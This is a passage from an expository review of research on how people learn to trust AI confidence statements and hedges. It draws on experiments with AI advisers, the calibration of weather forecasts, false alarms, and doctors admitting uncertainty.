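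Models now add disclaimers to some medical answers and not others, so a disclaimer could in principle mark a dangerous answer. Sharma and colleagues found more disclaimers on images that showed signs of serious disease, but a model is not necessarily more likely to make a mistake when the disease is serious. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) checked directly whether disclaimers were linked to harmful answers. They described ten eye problems to each model five times and judged whether each reply could cause harm.

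DeepSeek R1 included a disclaimer in 58% of its replies and ChatGPT-4o in 41%. DeepSeek's replies were no more likely to be harmful on problems where it gave more disclaimers. ChatGPT-4o's were slightly less likely to be harmful on such problems, though ten problems are too few to establish a pattern. All ten replies about a scratched cornea were potentially harmful, and DeepSeek included a disclaimer in all five of its replies while ChatGPT-4o included none. When the patient described sudden double vision, nine of the ten replies were potentially harmful, and neither model included a disclaimer in any of them.

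## How people learn from experience what an AI's confidence is worth

People can't tell from a fixed warning which of a chatbot's answers are wrong, but they may learn to tell by using the chatbot. If the man with high blood pressure checked every answer with a pharmacist for a month, he would learn how often the chatbot was wrong and whether it tended to say "I'm not sure" when it was. In most experiments on hedging, participants can't learn this way because they see only a few answers and never find out which were right.

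Knowing how often a chatbot is wrong helps users decide how much to trust it overall. To decide which answers to check, it also helps to know how much more often the chatbot is wrong when it says "I'm not sure." People can learn both within minutes, but the clearest evidence comes from experiments that told participants immediately whether each answer was right.

### Fifty rounds with immediate feedback

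In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people played 50 rounds of a guessing game. In each round, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, immediately found out whether their judgment was correct, and earned a cent if it was.

The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so watching them didn't help. The AI counted as right in half the rounds, so anyone who always or never believed it would score about 50%. To do better, people had to learn what the AI's confidence figures meant, and their meaning differed between four groups.

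| AI's confidence | Best rule | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Believe it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Believe it above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Believe it above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Believe it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. Over the same rounds, the share of its right answers that they accepted rose from about 72% to 92%. If they had just become warier of the AI, they would have rejected more of its right answers too.

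The reversed AI was more confident when it was wrong. People started below chance because they believed its high confidence figures, and 44% never learned the rule, meaning their accuracy over the last 20 rounds was 60% or lower. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% failed to learn. A real chatbot would resemble the reversed AI if it hedged the answers it had looked up and stated its guesses plainly.

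### Baseline trust and sensitivity

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model of how people turn the AI's stated confidence, c, into their own belief that it is right, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The log-odds of the AI's stated confidence c, log(c / (1 − c)), is zero when c is 50%, about 2.2 when it is 90% and about −2.2 when it is 10%. Baseline trust, b, is how far a person believes the AI whatever its confidence. Sensitivity, w, is how much the person's belief depends on the stated confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every figure at face value, while someone with w = 0 ignores the figures.

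After each round, the person compares what happened with what they believed. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is g − v, and it changes both numbers:

new b = b + (learning rate for b) × (g − v)

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

Suppose a person starts with b and w both at 0.6, close to the averages that Li and Steyvers estimated for the first round. The AI says it is 90% confident. The right-hand side of the first equation is 0.6 + 0.6 × 2.2, or 1.92, which corresponds to a belief of 87%. The AI turns out to be wrong, so the prediction error is −0.87. For mistakes by the overconfident AI, the estimated learning rates were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w:

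new b = 0.6 − 0.46 × 0.87 = 0.20

new w = 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.87 × 2.2 = 0.50

The table shows how this one mistake changes the person's beliefs, and what would happen if only b or only w changed.

| AI's stated confidence | Belief at the start | After one confident mistake | If only b fell, by 1 | If only w rose, by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 29% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 65% | 55% | 40% | 65% |
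| 90% | 87% | 79% | 71% | 98% |

A fall in b means the person trusts every answer less, while a rise in w means they trust high-confidence answers more and low-confidence answers less. The confident mistake mainly lowered b, so the person also became more doubtful about answers marked 50% confident.

A change in trust at every confidence level can still be warranted. The overconfident AI always overstated its confidence, and people's baseline trust in it fell from 0.62 to −1.9. Baseline trust in the underconfident AI rose from 0.57 to 2.5. Sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence also rose in these two groups and the standard group, from around 0.5 to almost 3. In the reversed group, people who learned the rule ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, so they believed the AI less when it was more confident. Those who didn't learn it ended at about zero, so on average their trust didn't vary with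 the AI's stated confidence.

The model matched people's choices in 75% of rounds, but it assumes that everyone revises their beliefs a little after every round. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each of 30 answers, participants learned whether the AI was right and restated how accurate they expected it to be. In 67% of cases, their stated estimate did not change.

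People may still have been learning in the two-thirds of cases where they didn't move the slider. By the standard formula the study used as a benchmark, someone whose belief of 70% carried as much weight as ten earlier observations should raise it to only about 73% after one more right answer. A person who thinks in round numbers might not report so small a change. People were more likely to change their reported belief when the result was further from what they had expected.

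A bigger reason for caution about the dot experiment is that its confidence figures were far more informative than those of real chatbots. They separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.99, so a perfect learner would have judged 97% of rounds correctly. At 0.8, which is more typical of real models, a perfect learner would judge only about 72% correctly, and frequent exceptions would make the rule harder to discover. The participants also had no opinion of their own about the dots, whereas chatbot users often have one about the question they are asking.

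### When confident answers turn out wrong

Earlier experiments tested what happens when an AI's confidence is misleading for a while and then improves. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people answered 50 questions about obscure capital cities with the help of an AI agent called Marvin. Marvin's answers began with words such as "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure, maybe". Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up instead. They saw how they had done after each question.

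One group saw an AI that always sounded confident when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong, and they made good decisions 97% of the time. A second group saw five answers among the first 20 that were right but hedged. They made good decisions only 66% of the time during the misleading rounds, but 98% afterwards. A third group saw five confident mistakes among the first 20 answers and improved only from 76% to 86%, even though the AI's wording was reliable for the last 30 questions.

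The confident mistakes also made people rely more on doubtful answers: they did so 9% of the time, compared with 3% in a comparison group, even though every doubtful answer was wrong. They seem to have become less sure what any of the wording meant, since a general loss of trust would have made them rely on doubtful answers less. In Li and Steyvers' model, this would be a fall in sensitivity. However, each group had only 25 people, and Zhou and colleagues left out the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, which probably makes people look like better learners than they are.

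People in the dot experiment coped much better with overconfidence, probably because that AI was still more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Once they learned to believe it only when its stated confidence was above about 75%, they could catch most of its mistakes. Marvin worded its confident mistakes just like its confident right answers, so people couldn't have used the wording to tell them apart. Feedback can teach people to correct for an AI's poor calibration, but only if the AI signals right and wrong answers differently.

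Another group of 25 saw only the opening words of Marvin's answers and got no feedback. They were willing to rely on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those with openings like "I'm certain". So people may start out treating an answer with no stated level of confidence as a confident one, and if that answer is wrong, it could do the same damage as a confident mistake.

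Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured in money the damage done by an AI's confident mistakes. Participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with an AI's answer and a confidence figure. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then saw the result. The AI's confidence was informative except in a short stretch after the tenth question, when some groups saw a run of confident mistakes.

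| Confident mistakes in a row | Change in average bet | Good judgements up to question 40 | Good judgements after question 40 | Later winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 92% | 92% | $2.07 |
| 1 | −0.5 cents | 87% | 88% | $1.88 |
| 3 | −0.8 cents | 84% | 82% | $1.93 |
| 5 | −1.4 cents | 86% | 90% | $1.58 |
| 7 | −1.2 cents | 80% | 86% | $1.47 |
| 9 | −0.9 cents | 72% | 84% | $1.18 |

(Winnings are from question 19 onwards. The fall after a single mistake was not statistically significant.) By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five or more mistakes had become better at telling when the AI was right, but they had not regained the confidence to act on it, and their bets had hardly risen. Five right answers given with low confidence reduced later winnings less than five confident mistakes did. People went on to earn an average of 4.2 cents per question after the low-confidence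 answers, 4.0 after the confident mistakes and 5.2 after neither.

In Dhuliawala and colleagues' study, people bet on their own judgements, so someone who was sure the AI was wrong could bet the full 10 cents. A low bet therefore shows that a person was unsure how to interpret the AI, which is not quite the same as distrusting it. The researchers nevertheless treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI.

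Some of the lasting caution was also reasonable. By the end, a typical participant who had seen five confident mistakes would have seen about 14 right answers given with confidence of 70% or more. Someone who gave every question equal weight would conclude that such answers were right about 74% of the time. They could make a better estimate only by noticing that the AI had changed. The caution lasted only within a short session, which took less than seven minutes on average.

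Confident mistakes on one subject also reduced trust in the AI on another. When those mistakes were all about maths or all about trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. People distinguished between the subjects to some extent, but the drop on the subject without such mistakes was still more than half as large. By the same pattern, a chatbot that was confidently wrong about a herbal remedy would lose some of the man's trust in its answers about common drugs.

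### Telling people that the AI is overconfident

A developer might tell users how reliable the AI's confidence is so that they don't have to learn it from experience. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, using photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants named the city, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

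In the first experiment, 126 people practised on ten photographs without learning the right answers. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed that it was underconfident. Most thought the AI's confidence figures were about right. They then followed the overconfident AI more, and the underconfident AI less, than others followed the well-calibrated one. Advice raised accuracy by 12 percentage points with the well-calibrated AI, but by only about 7 with each of the others.

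In the second experiment, another 126 people first read a statement saying whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. After each practice photograph, they also saw whether their final answer was right. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly, but advice still raised their accuracy by only 7 or 8 points.

People with the overconfident AI lost trust in its accuracy, when they should have distrusted only its stated confidence. The adoption rate for its advice fell from 70% to 46%, below the 59% for the well-calibrated AI, even though both were right equally often. People followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. Those with the underconfident AI also came to trust its accuracy less, although they had been told in the statement that it was right more often than it claimed. Li and colleagues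 suggest that overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill, so either can make people doubt the AI's competence.

This result is less encouraging than the dot experiment's, but these participants had ten practice rounds instead of 50, and they had opinions of their own about the photographs. They also had to recognize that the AI's confidence was inflated without concluding that its answers were worse. In the dot experiment, people could succeed just by learning which confidence figures went with right answers.

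### Confidence for each case in the cockpit

In a much older study, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 flight instructors each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its continually updated confidence.

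Pilots with the updated figures had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. The overall reliability figure, like a general disclaimer, was the same in every case.

A pilot also gets quick feedback from the aircraft. If a response to ice is wrong, the handling may get worse within moments, while there is still time to try something else. The updated confidence may have helped mainly by showing pilots when to watch for such changes. With only 15 instructors in each group, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from better information on each approach rather than from learning over the 28 approaches.

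### When nobody reveals the right answer

Outside the laboratory, people rarely get feedback so quickly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they are poorly equipped to notice errors. People can check a weather forecast the next day, but the results of financial or dietary advice can take years to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes besides bad advice, and some historical or political questions never get a final answer.

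Jones and colleagues tested what people learn with and without feedback. Students first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others.

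Across the experiments, when students saw the right answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so they failed to learn even that an assistant was always wrong. That should be much easier to learn than how well an assistant's confidence matches its accuracy.

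Feedback did not fully protect students from being misled. In the first experiment, after students had seen four wrong answers corrected, the unhelpful assistant still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question. The researchers had chosen that question because the student felt unsure about it, which is also when people are most likely to consult a chatbot. But this was a harsh test, because the assistant had been instructed to mislead. Most chatbots make mistakes less consistently and argue less persistently for their wrong answers.

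People can also come to rely on an AI more or less over time without learning anything about its accuracy, as the self-rated experts did in the finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues.

### A week of earnings estimates

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash, who could compare an AI tool's estimates of their earnings with what they actually earned. The tool also recommended which hours to work. Drivers could use it for up to seven days within two weeks, and 33 completed all seven. Some drivers saw only average earnings for each hour and for the week. Others also saw a low and a high estimate, and some of these read a hedged description, which said what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you will earn".

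On days when drivers felt they had earned at least as much as the tool estimated, they trusted it more and were about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on it. Chen and colleagues describe this as an effect of perceived accuracy, but a driver who earns twice the estimate has also received an inaccurate estimate. If drivers forgive underestimates, a tool could gain their trust by always estimating low.

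Before using the tool, drivers who saw ranges trusted it more than those who saw only averages (4.18 against 3.34 on a five-point scale), but hedged wording removed this advantage. During the trial, drivers who saw hedged ranges trusted the tool significantly less than those who saw unhedged ones. Yet the drivers who saw hedged ranges were about 27 percentage points more likely to keep relying on it than those who saw only averages.

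These drivers trusted the tool less but relied on it more, perhaps because hedging gave them more realistic expectations and so less reason to give up. But a driver who skipped the next day's survey counted as no longer relying on the tool, so the measure partly reflects who stayed in the study. Each group also had only about 13 drivers. Drivers who saw daily totals without ranges or hedges kept relying on the tool just as often, so hedging may not have been the reason.

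Interviews with seven of the drivers show how hard it is to learn from this kind of feedback. Two wrongly thought the estimates left out tips and bonuses, so they were comparing the wrong figures. Two found the low estimates, which the tool based on the lowest tenth of past earnings, too low to believe. If such an estimate is accurate for a whole week, earnings should fall below it in only about one week in ten, so a driver would need months to check it. Three drivers said their first day or two had affected how willing they were to follow the tool afterwards.

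### Questioning the chatbot itself

Chatbot users can also look for feedback by questioning an answer. Biswas and Lin analysed real conversations and found that 28.7% of the 368,644 messages responding to a checkable claim or recommendation either asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

Users were only slightly more likely, by about 10%, to ask for evidence or confirmation rather than go along with the answer when the AI's reply expressed uncertainty. In conversations about technical problems, users made more of these requests and disputed the answer less often when the reply was uncertain. This is weak evidence that hedging prompts people to check, partly because the records don't include what users looked up elsewhere.

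Biswas and Lin found no consistent evidence that questioning one of a chatbot's answers makes people more likely to question the next, as it should if catching a mistake made them more careful. When they compared messages within the same conversation, the estimates ranged from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 8, depending on the method and on which conversations they included. Across all conversations, people were 25.5 points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but mostly because some conversations contain far more questioning than others throughout. Biswas and Lin did not record whether the chatbot's answers were right or follow users from one conversation to the next, so people may have learned over weeks without it appearing in these data.

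Asking a chatbot to confirm its answer is also a poor way to check it, because the confirmation comes from the same system. Users could check a source instead, but many answers don't provide one, and a mention of "research" isn't enough to find one. In these records, 31.9% of replies mentioned research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.3% included a web address. The records may be missing some platforms' links.

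Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, 14% of those about technical problems were in the tenth with the most frequent questioning, compared with 5% of those about writing. Technical answers may have contained more mistakes, but they are also easier to test. A programmer can run the suggested code and see it fail, while someone who asks about a herbal remedy may never find out whether the answer was right.

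## Weather forecasts and trust in stated uncertainty

Unlike most chatbot answers, a rain forecast comes with a probability, and people know by the end of the day whether it rained. Weather is therefore the best place to see how people respond to stated uncertainty when they can check it. However, Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues note that forecasters now have reliable probabilities for many kinds of weather but rarely share them with outside users, partly because they worry that the public won't understand them.

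### Checking a 20% chance of rain

A single wet day can't show that a 20% forecast of rain was wrong. Researchers check such forecasts by grouping all the days with the same forecast and counting how many were wet. The table shows these counts for 100 made-up days.

| Forecast chance of rain | Days | Wet days expected | Wet days observed | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
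| 20% | 20 | 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 16 | 3.2 |
| All | 100 | 34 | 31 | 13.2 |

The second to fourth columns test calibration, and only the 20% row looks wrong. The last column gives an overall score. For each day, let f be the forecast and x be 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. The squared error is (f − x)², and its average here is 13.2 / 100, or 0.132. Someone who forecast 31% every day, the average for the period, would have an error of 0.214. The skill score is the proportion by which the forecaster beats that:

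skill = 1 − 0.132 / 0.214 = 38%

Forecasting 31% every day would give perfect calibration and no skill.

The result in the 20% row may also be due to bad luck. A well-calibrated forecaster would see no more than one wet day in 20 about 7% of the time, so a fair test needs far more days. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared about 169,000 of the American broadcaster's online forecasts, for 42 places over 14 months, with hourly rain records. The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times. If those forecasts had been well calibrated, it would almost certainly have rained on between 18.5% and 21.5% of the days. It rained on 5.5% of them, or about 270 days instead of nearly 1,000.

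People could take same-day forecasts of 40% to 90% at face value. The Weather Channel's same-day skill score was 44% in the cooler half of the year and about 23% in the warmer half. Bickel and Kim compare these scores with earlier results from Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler. In 1977, Murphy and Winkler found an average skill of about 31% in a sample of US National Weather Service forecasts. In 1992, they reported same-day scores of 57% for the cooler months and 37% for the warmer ones.

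### Why the low chances were too high

Many people believe that broadcasters exaggerate small chances of rain on purpose. In a passage from *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) quoted by Econlib, the forecaster Nate Silver says that most commercial forecasts have a "wet bias", "probably deliberately so", while the National Weather Service's forecasts are well calibrated. Broadcasters have a plausible motive, since a viewer who gets soaked is more likely to complain than one who carries an umbrella unnecessarily.

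Bickel and Kim's data show the exaggeration but not the motive for it, and suggest it may have come from the software that produced the percentages. The Weather Channel's forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and the software then adjusted the percentages to match. It counted anything up to 29% as a dry forecast and seems to have treated all dry percentages as nearly the same.

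The Weather Channel's avoidance of 50% is similarly ambiguous. According to another extract from Silver, in the blog post *tut tut tut looks like rain* (2012), the company for years rounded 50% up to 60% or down to 40% because an even chance might seem wishy-washy. Bickel and Kim's data include 4,082 forecasts of 60% for eight days ahead, but only 95 of 50%. Human forecasters rarely edited forecasts that far ahead, so the gap came from the software, whether or not anyone designed it that way. In a later paper, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim attribute the avoidance to the company's "forecasting policies and tools".

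An AI company could have the same motive to overstate doubt, because users may blame it more for a confident mistake than for a needless hedge. A regular user could correct for a consistent exaggeration by reading 20% as 5%, but only after noticing it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) suggests that people may not notice. Participants given predictions about rain or loan approvals trusted random predictions least, but trusted calibrated and uncalibrated ones about equally. Their trust did not change significantly between the first scenario and the last.

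The probabilities from newer forecasting systems need checking too. *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting* (Kurki and Cabrera, 2025) reports that neural networks for very short-range forecasts can produce poorly calibrated probabilities, and that the usual measure of calibration error can miss this when rainfall amounts matter. *Radar Maxima* (2025) reports that one weather model's raw forecasts of heavy rain at 399 stations exaggerated the risk and had almost no skill.

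### Salting the roads

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc used a game to test whether stated uncertainty improves decisions, and published the results in 2012. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the fullest account. Each participant played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter days, they saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. They then saw the actual temperature. Participants who finished with more than $24,000 of virtual money received one real dollar for every $1,000 above that.

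Salting is worthwhile when the expected penalty exceeds the cost of salt. If p is the chance of frost, that means:

p × $6,000 > $1,000, or p > 1/6

The best rule is therefore to salt whenever the chance of frost is at least 17%. One group saw only a temperature, such as 35°F. Another also saw a percentage ("there is a 20% chance the temperature will be 32°F or less"), and a third saw the same chance as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A fourth wasn't shown the chance of frost but got advice from a computer that followed this rule.

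The table gives results for the roughly 150 participants who started with the more accurate forecasts. The avoidable cost is the expected amount they lost per day compared with following the best rule. The last two columns cover the nights that were hardest to judge, when the chance of frost was between 10% and 23%.

| Forecast | Avoidable cost per day | Trust (1 to 5) | Salted when they shouldn't have | Didn't salt when they should have |
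|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| Temperature and frequency | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

Forecasts that gave the chance of frost, whether as a percentage or a frequency, led to significantly better decisions and more trust than a temperature alone. The extra trust was at least partly warranted, because LeClerc asked how far participants trusted the forecast to help them decide, and a forecast with an accurate chance of frost helps more.

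However, on nights when the chance of frost was only just high enough to justify salting, people who saw that chance as a percentage salted less often than people who saw only a temperature. A 20% chance sounds small, and few participants worked out that it was large enough to act on. Similarly, a chatbot that reported a 10% chance of error in an answer about a drug dose might reassure users who should check with a pharmacist.

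Computer advice alone did not significantly help in that experiment. In a second, explaining how the computer reached its advice did not affect trust or the average quality of decisions. In a third, advice combined with percentages or frequencies led to better decisions than a temperature alone. LeClerc suggests that people differ in how much risk they will accept and want information they can apply to their own limits.

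### Trust after bad forecasts

For half of the first experiment, LeClerc raised the forecasts' average error from about 3°F to 6.5°F. The avoidable cost rose from $140 to $521 a day for people who saw only temperatures, and from $91 to $355 for those who also saw percentages. The increase was significantly smaller for the groups given stated chances, taken together, than for the groups without them.

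People who saw percentages or frequencies trusted the forecasts more overall, but when the forecasts got worse, their trust did not fall significantly less than other people's. These ratings support a weaker claim than LeClerc's conclusion that stated uncertainty acts as "a sort of insulation against distrust".

The order of the forecasts mattered. Stating the chance of frost did not significantly improve decisions or trust among participants who saw the inaccurate forecasts first. Their trust in the later, accurate forecasts averaged 2.36, compared with 2.86 among participants who saw the accurate forecasts first. Early errors had a similar lasting effect in the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues. These results suggest that an AI adviser may not regain users' trust by giving honest percentages after they have seen it make a run of large mistakes.

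### Warnings that cry wolf

A needless hedge resembles a false alarm, and forecasters have long worried that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this with the salting game. The dissertation describes a matching experiment with 354 participants in the final analysis. The penalty was now $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was at least 20%. The computer advised everyone except a comparison group, recommending salt at a different threshold for each advised group. Half of the advised participants also saw the chance of frost as a percentage.

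Raising the threshold reduced false alarms but left more frosts without a warning. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Computer advised salt at | False alarms | Frosts without a warning | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 38 of 56 warnings (68%) | 0 of 18 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% or more | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 of 18 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% or more | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 of 18 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
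| 40% or more | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 of 18 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

There was a modest cry-wolf effect. Average trust across both formats rose by 0.43 points between the top and bottom rows, a little under half a standard deviation. People followed the advice most closely at the middle two thresholds. At 40% they followed it less, although they said they trusted it as much as at 30%.

Adding percentages worked better than reducing false alarms. At the 20% threshold, it cut the expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a day and made people follow the advice more, while its effect on trust narrowly missed significance (p = .09). Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on cost, trust or how much people followed the advice. But this was a weak test of whether fewer false alarms help, because the share of false alarms fell only from 64% to 60%. Even the most selective computer was wrong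 in more than half of its warnings.

Many of those false alarms were good advice. When the chance of frost is 25% and the penalty is five times the cost of salt, people should salt, even though the temperature will stay above freezing on three out of four such nights. Similarly, hedging on a correct answer isn't necessarily a mistake if an error would be serious enough.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

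Field studies disagree about whether false alarms do much harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, who surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, reported in 2019 that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents took protective action. Residents' estimates of that share were also unrelated to the true figure.

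One of the two studies measured deaths, which are a more objective outcome than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. The other study, a survey, did not rely on inferring behaviour from deaths, but what people report to researchers may not match what they do in an emergency.

People also ignore warnings for other reasons. LeClerc cites a study by Nagele and Trainor in which people inside the area of a tornado warning were no more likely to seek shelter than people outside it. In the hurricane research LeClerc reviews, some residents give earlier false alarms as a reason for staying put, but most people who have evacuated unnecessarily say they would do so again. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how the mayor of the town of Carnation drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and found that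 "nobody's coming up". One town's experience can show that people sometimes stop responding, but not how often they do.

### What people make of a percentage

The broadest summary is *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020), a living review that began with 327 studies and grows as the researchers add new ones. Nearly all the studies that compared forecasts with and without probabilities found that people given probabilities made better decisions, trusted the information more or understood it better. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), is slightly more guarded. It concludes that ordinary people can use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that probabilities then generally improve decisions.

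The agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Joslyn is an author of at least eight of the 15 papers that Ripberger and colleagues cite for the advantage of probabilities. The participants in the salting experiments were psychology students playing for a few dollars.

According to the review, the benefits apply to specific probabilities, but a broad statement that nobody can know the future for certain can undermine trust in a forecast. This matters for chatbot developers because a general disclaimer under a chat window is much more like that broad statement than like a forecast of a 20% chance of rain.

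People can also understand a percentage without knowing what it is a percentage of. In several studies, many people could not say what a 30% chance of rain referred to, for example the share of similar days with rain somewhere in the area. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed about AI confidence figures had the same trouble.

Words of doubt are even less precise. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how language models describe risk, cites evidence that experts and the public interpret expressions of probability very differently. Yet Schulze, Popovic and Fleischhut (2022), in *How to communicate uncertainty in weather warnings to the public?*, found that people responded the same way to weather warnings whether these gave the probability in numbers or in words. Both findings can be true, because differences between individuals may cancel out in an average. In the same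 study, it helped more to tell people how low the probability usually is when weather services issue a warning. That gives them a reference point, which participants in the salting study lacked when they dismissed a 20% chance of frost.

### From rain to chatbots

The salting rule applies directly to AI advice. Checking an answer is worthwhile when:

chance of error > cost of checking / cost of acting on a wrong answer

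Suppose the man with high blood pressure needs $2 worth of time to check an answer, for example by ringing a pharmacist. If a wrong answer about ibuprofen would do him $200 of harm, he should check it whenever the chance of error is above 1%. If a wrong answer about a houseplant would cost him $10, he should check it only when the chance is above 20%. If the adviser told him that each answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, he could check the first and accept the second. If it said only "I'm not sure", he couldn't tell whether the chance of error was above or below either threshold.

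This works only if the 5% is accurate, which is much harder to check for a chatbot than for a rain forecast. Bickel and Kim could group thousands of 20% forecasts because they all concerned the same kind of event, and a rain gauge recorded whether it rained each time. A chatbot may express uncertainty about a drug, a tax form and a medieval battle in a single afternoon. Its user sees few hedges on any one subject and often never learns which of the hedged answers were right. Developers can test a chatbot on thousands of questions with known answers, but it may not be as well calibrated on the questions people ask it.

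A chance of rain also expresses a different kind of doubt from "I'm not sure", because it describes the weather rather than the adviser. In the studies by Gaertig and Simmons, people held doubt against advisers only when the advisers were unsure of themselves.

Weather research offers much less evidence on abstention, because forecasters hardly ever decline to forecast. When they know nothing about a particular day, they can still give the average chance of rain for the season. The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead were worse than that average, with skill scores of −12% and −8%, so giving the average would have served the public better. A chatbot that doesn't know a drug's side effects often has no such average to offer, so a plain "I don't know" may be its most accurate reply. None of these weather experiments tested whether people would trust today's forecast more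 if the forecaster said "I don't know" about next week.

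## Doctors and health officials who admit uncertainty

Suppose the man with high blood pressure asks his doctor whether the herbal remedy is safe with his tablets, and the doctor isn't sure. He may never learn whether the doctor's doubt was justified, whereas he would know by evening whether a rain forecast had been right. He does have other ways to judge the doubt, since he can ask why the doctor is unsure, and he may have known the doctor for years.

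A doctor's admission of uncertainty about a remedy could change a patient's trust in the doctor, his belief that the remedy is safe, and the quality of his decision about taking it. These can change separately. He might admire the doctor's honesty, begin to doubt the remedy, and still take it because a friend strongly recommends it. Medical studies often measure only one of the three, or measure patients' satisfaction, which mixes them.

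### How doctors word their doubts

In 2002, Ogden and colleagues asked 66 GPs and 550 patients in England how 14 signs of uncertainty would affect a patient's confidence. Six were statements, such as "I don't know", and eight were actions, such as looking something up in a book. According to *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022), a review of 19 studies, people expected open admissions to reduce confidence but thought looking something up was harmless or even a good sign. Patients expected more damage from open admissions than the GPs did.

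A doctor who looks something up in a book also reveals a gap in their knowledge, but the patient can see them filling it. Remarks such as "Let's see what happens" did badly in the survey, perhaps because the doctor seems to offer nothing. Yet waiting is often sensible. Dahm and colleagues note that most symptoms seen in primary care clear up within three months, and that a third may never be explained. Even competent doctors will therefore often have to admit ignorance, and patients who take every admission as a sign of incompetence will underrate them.

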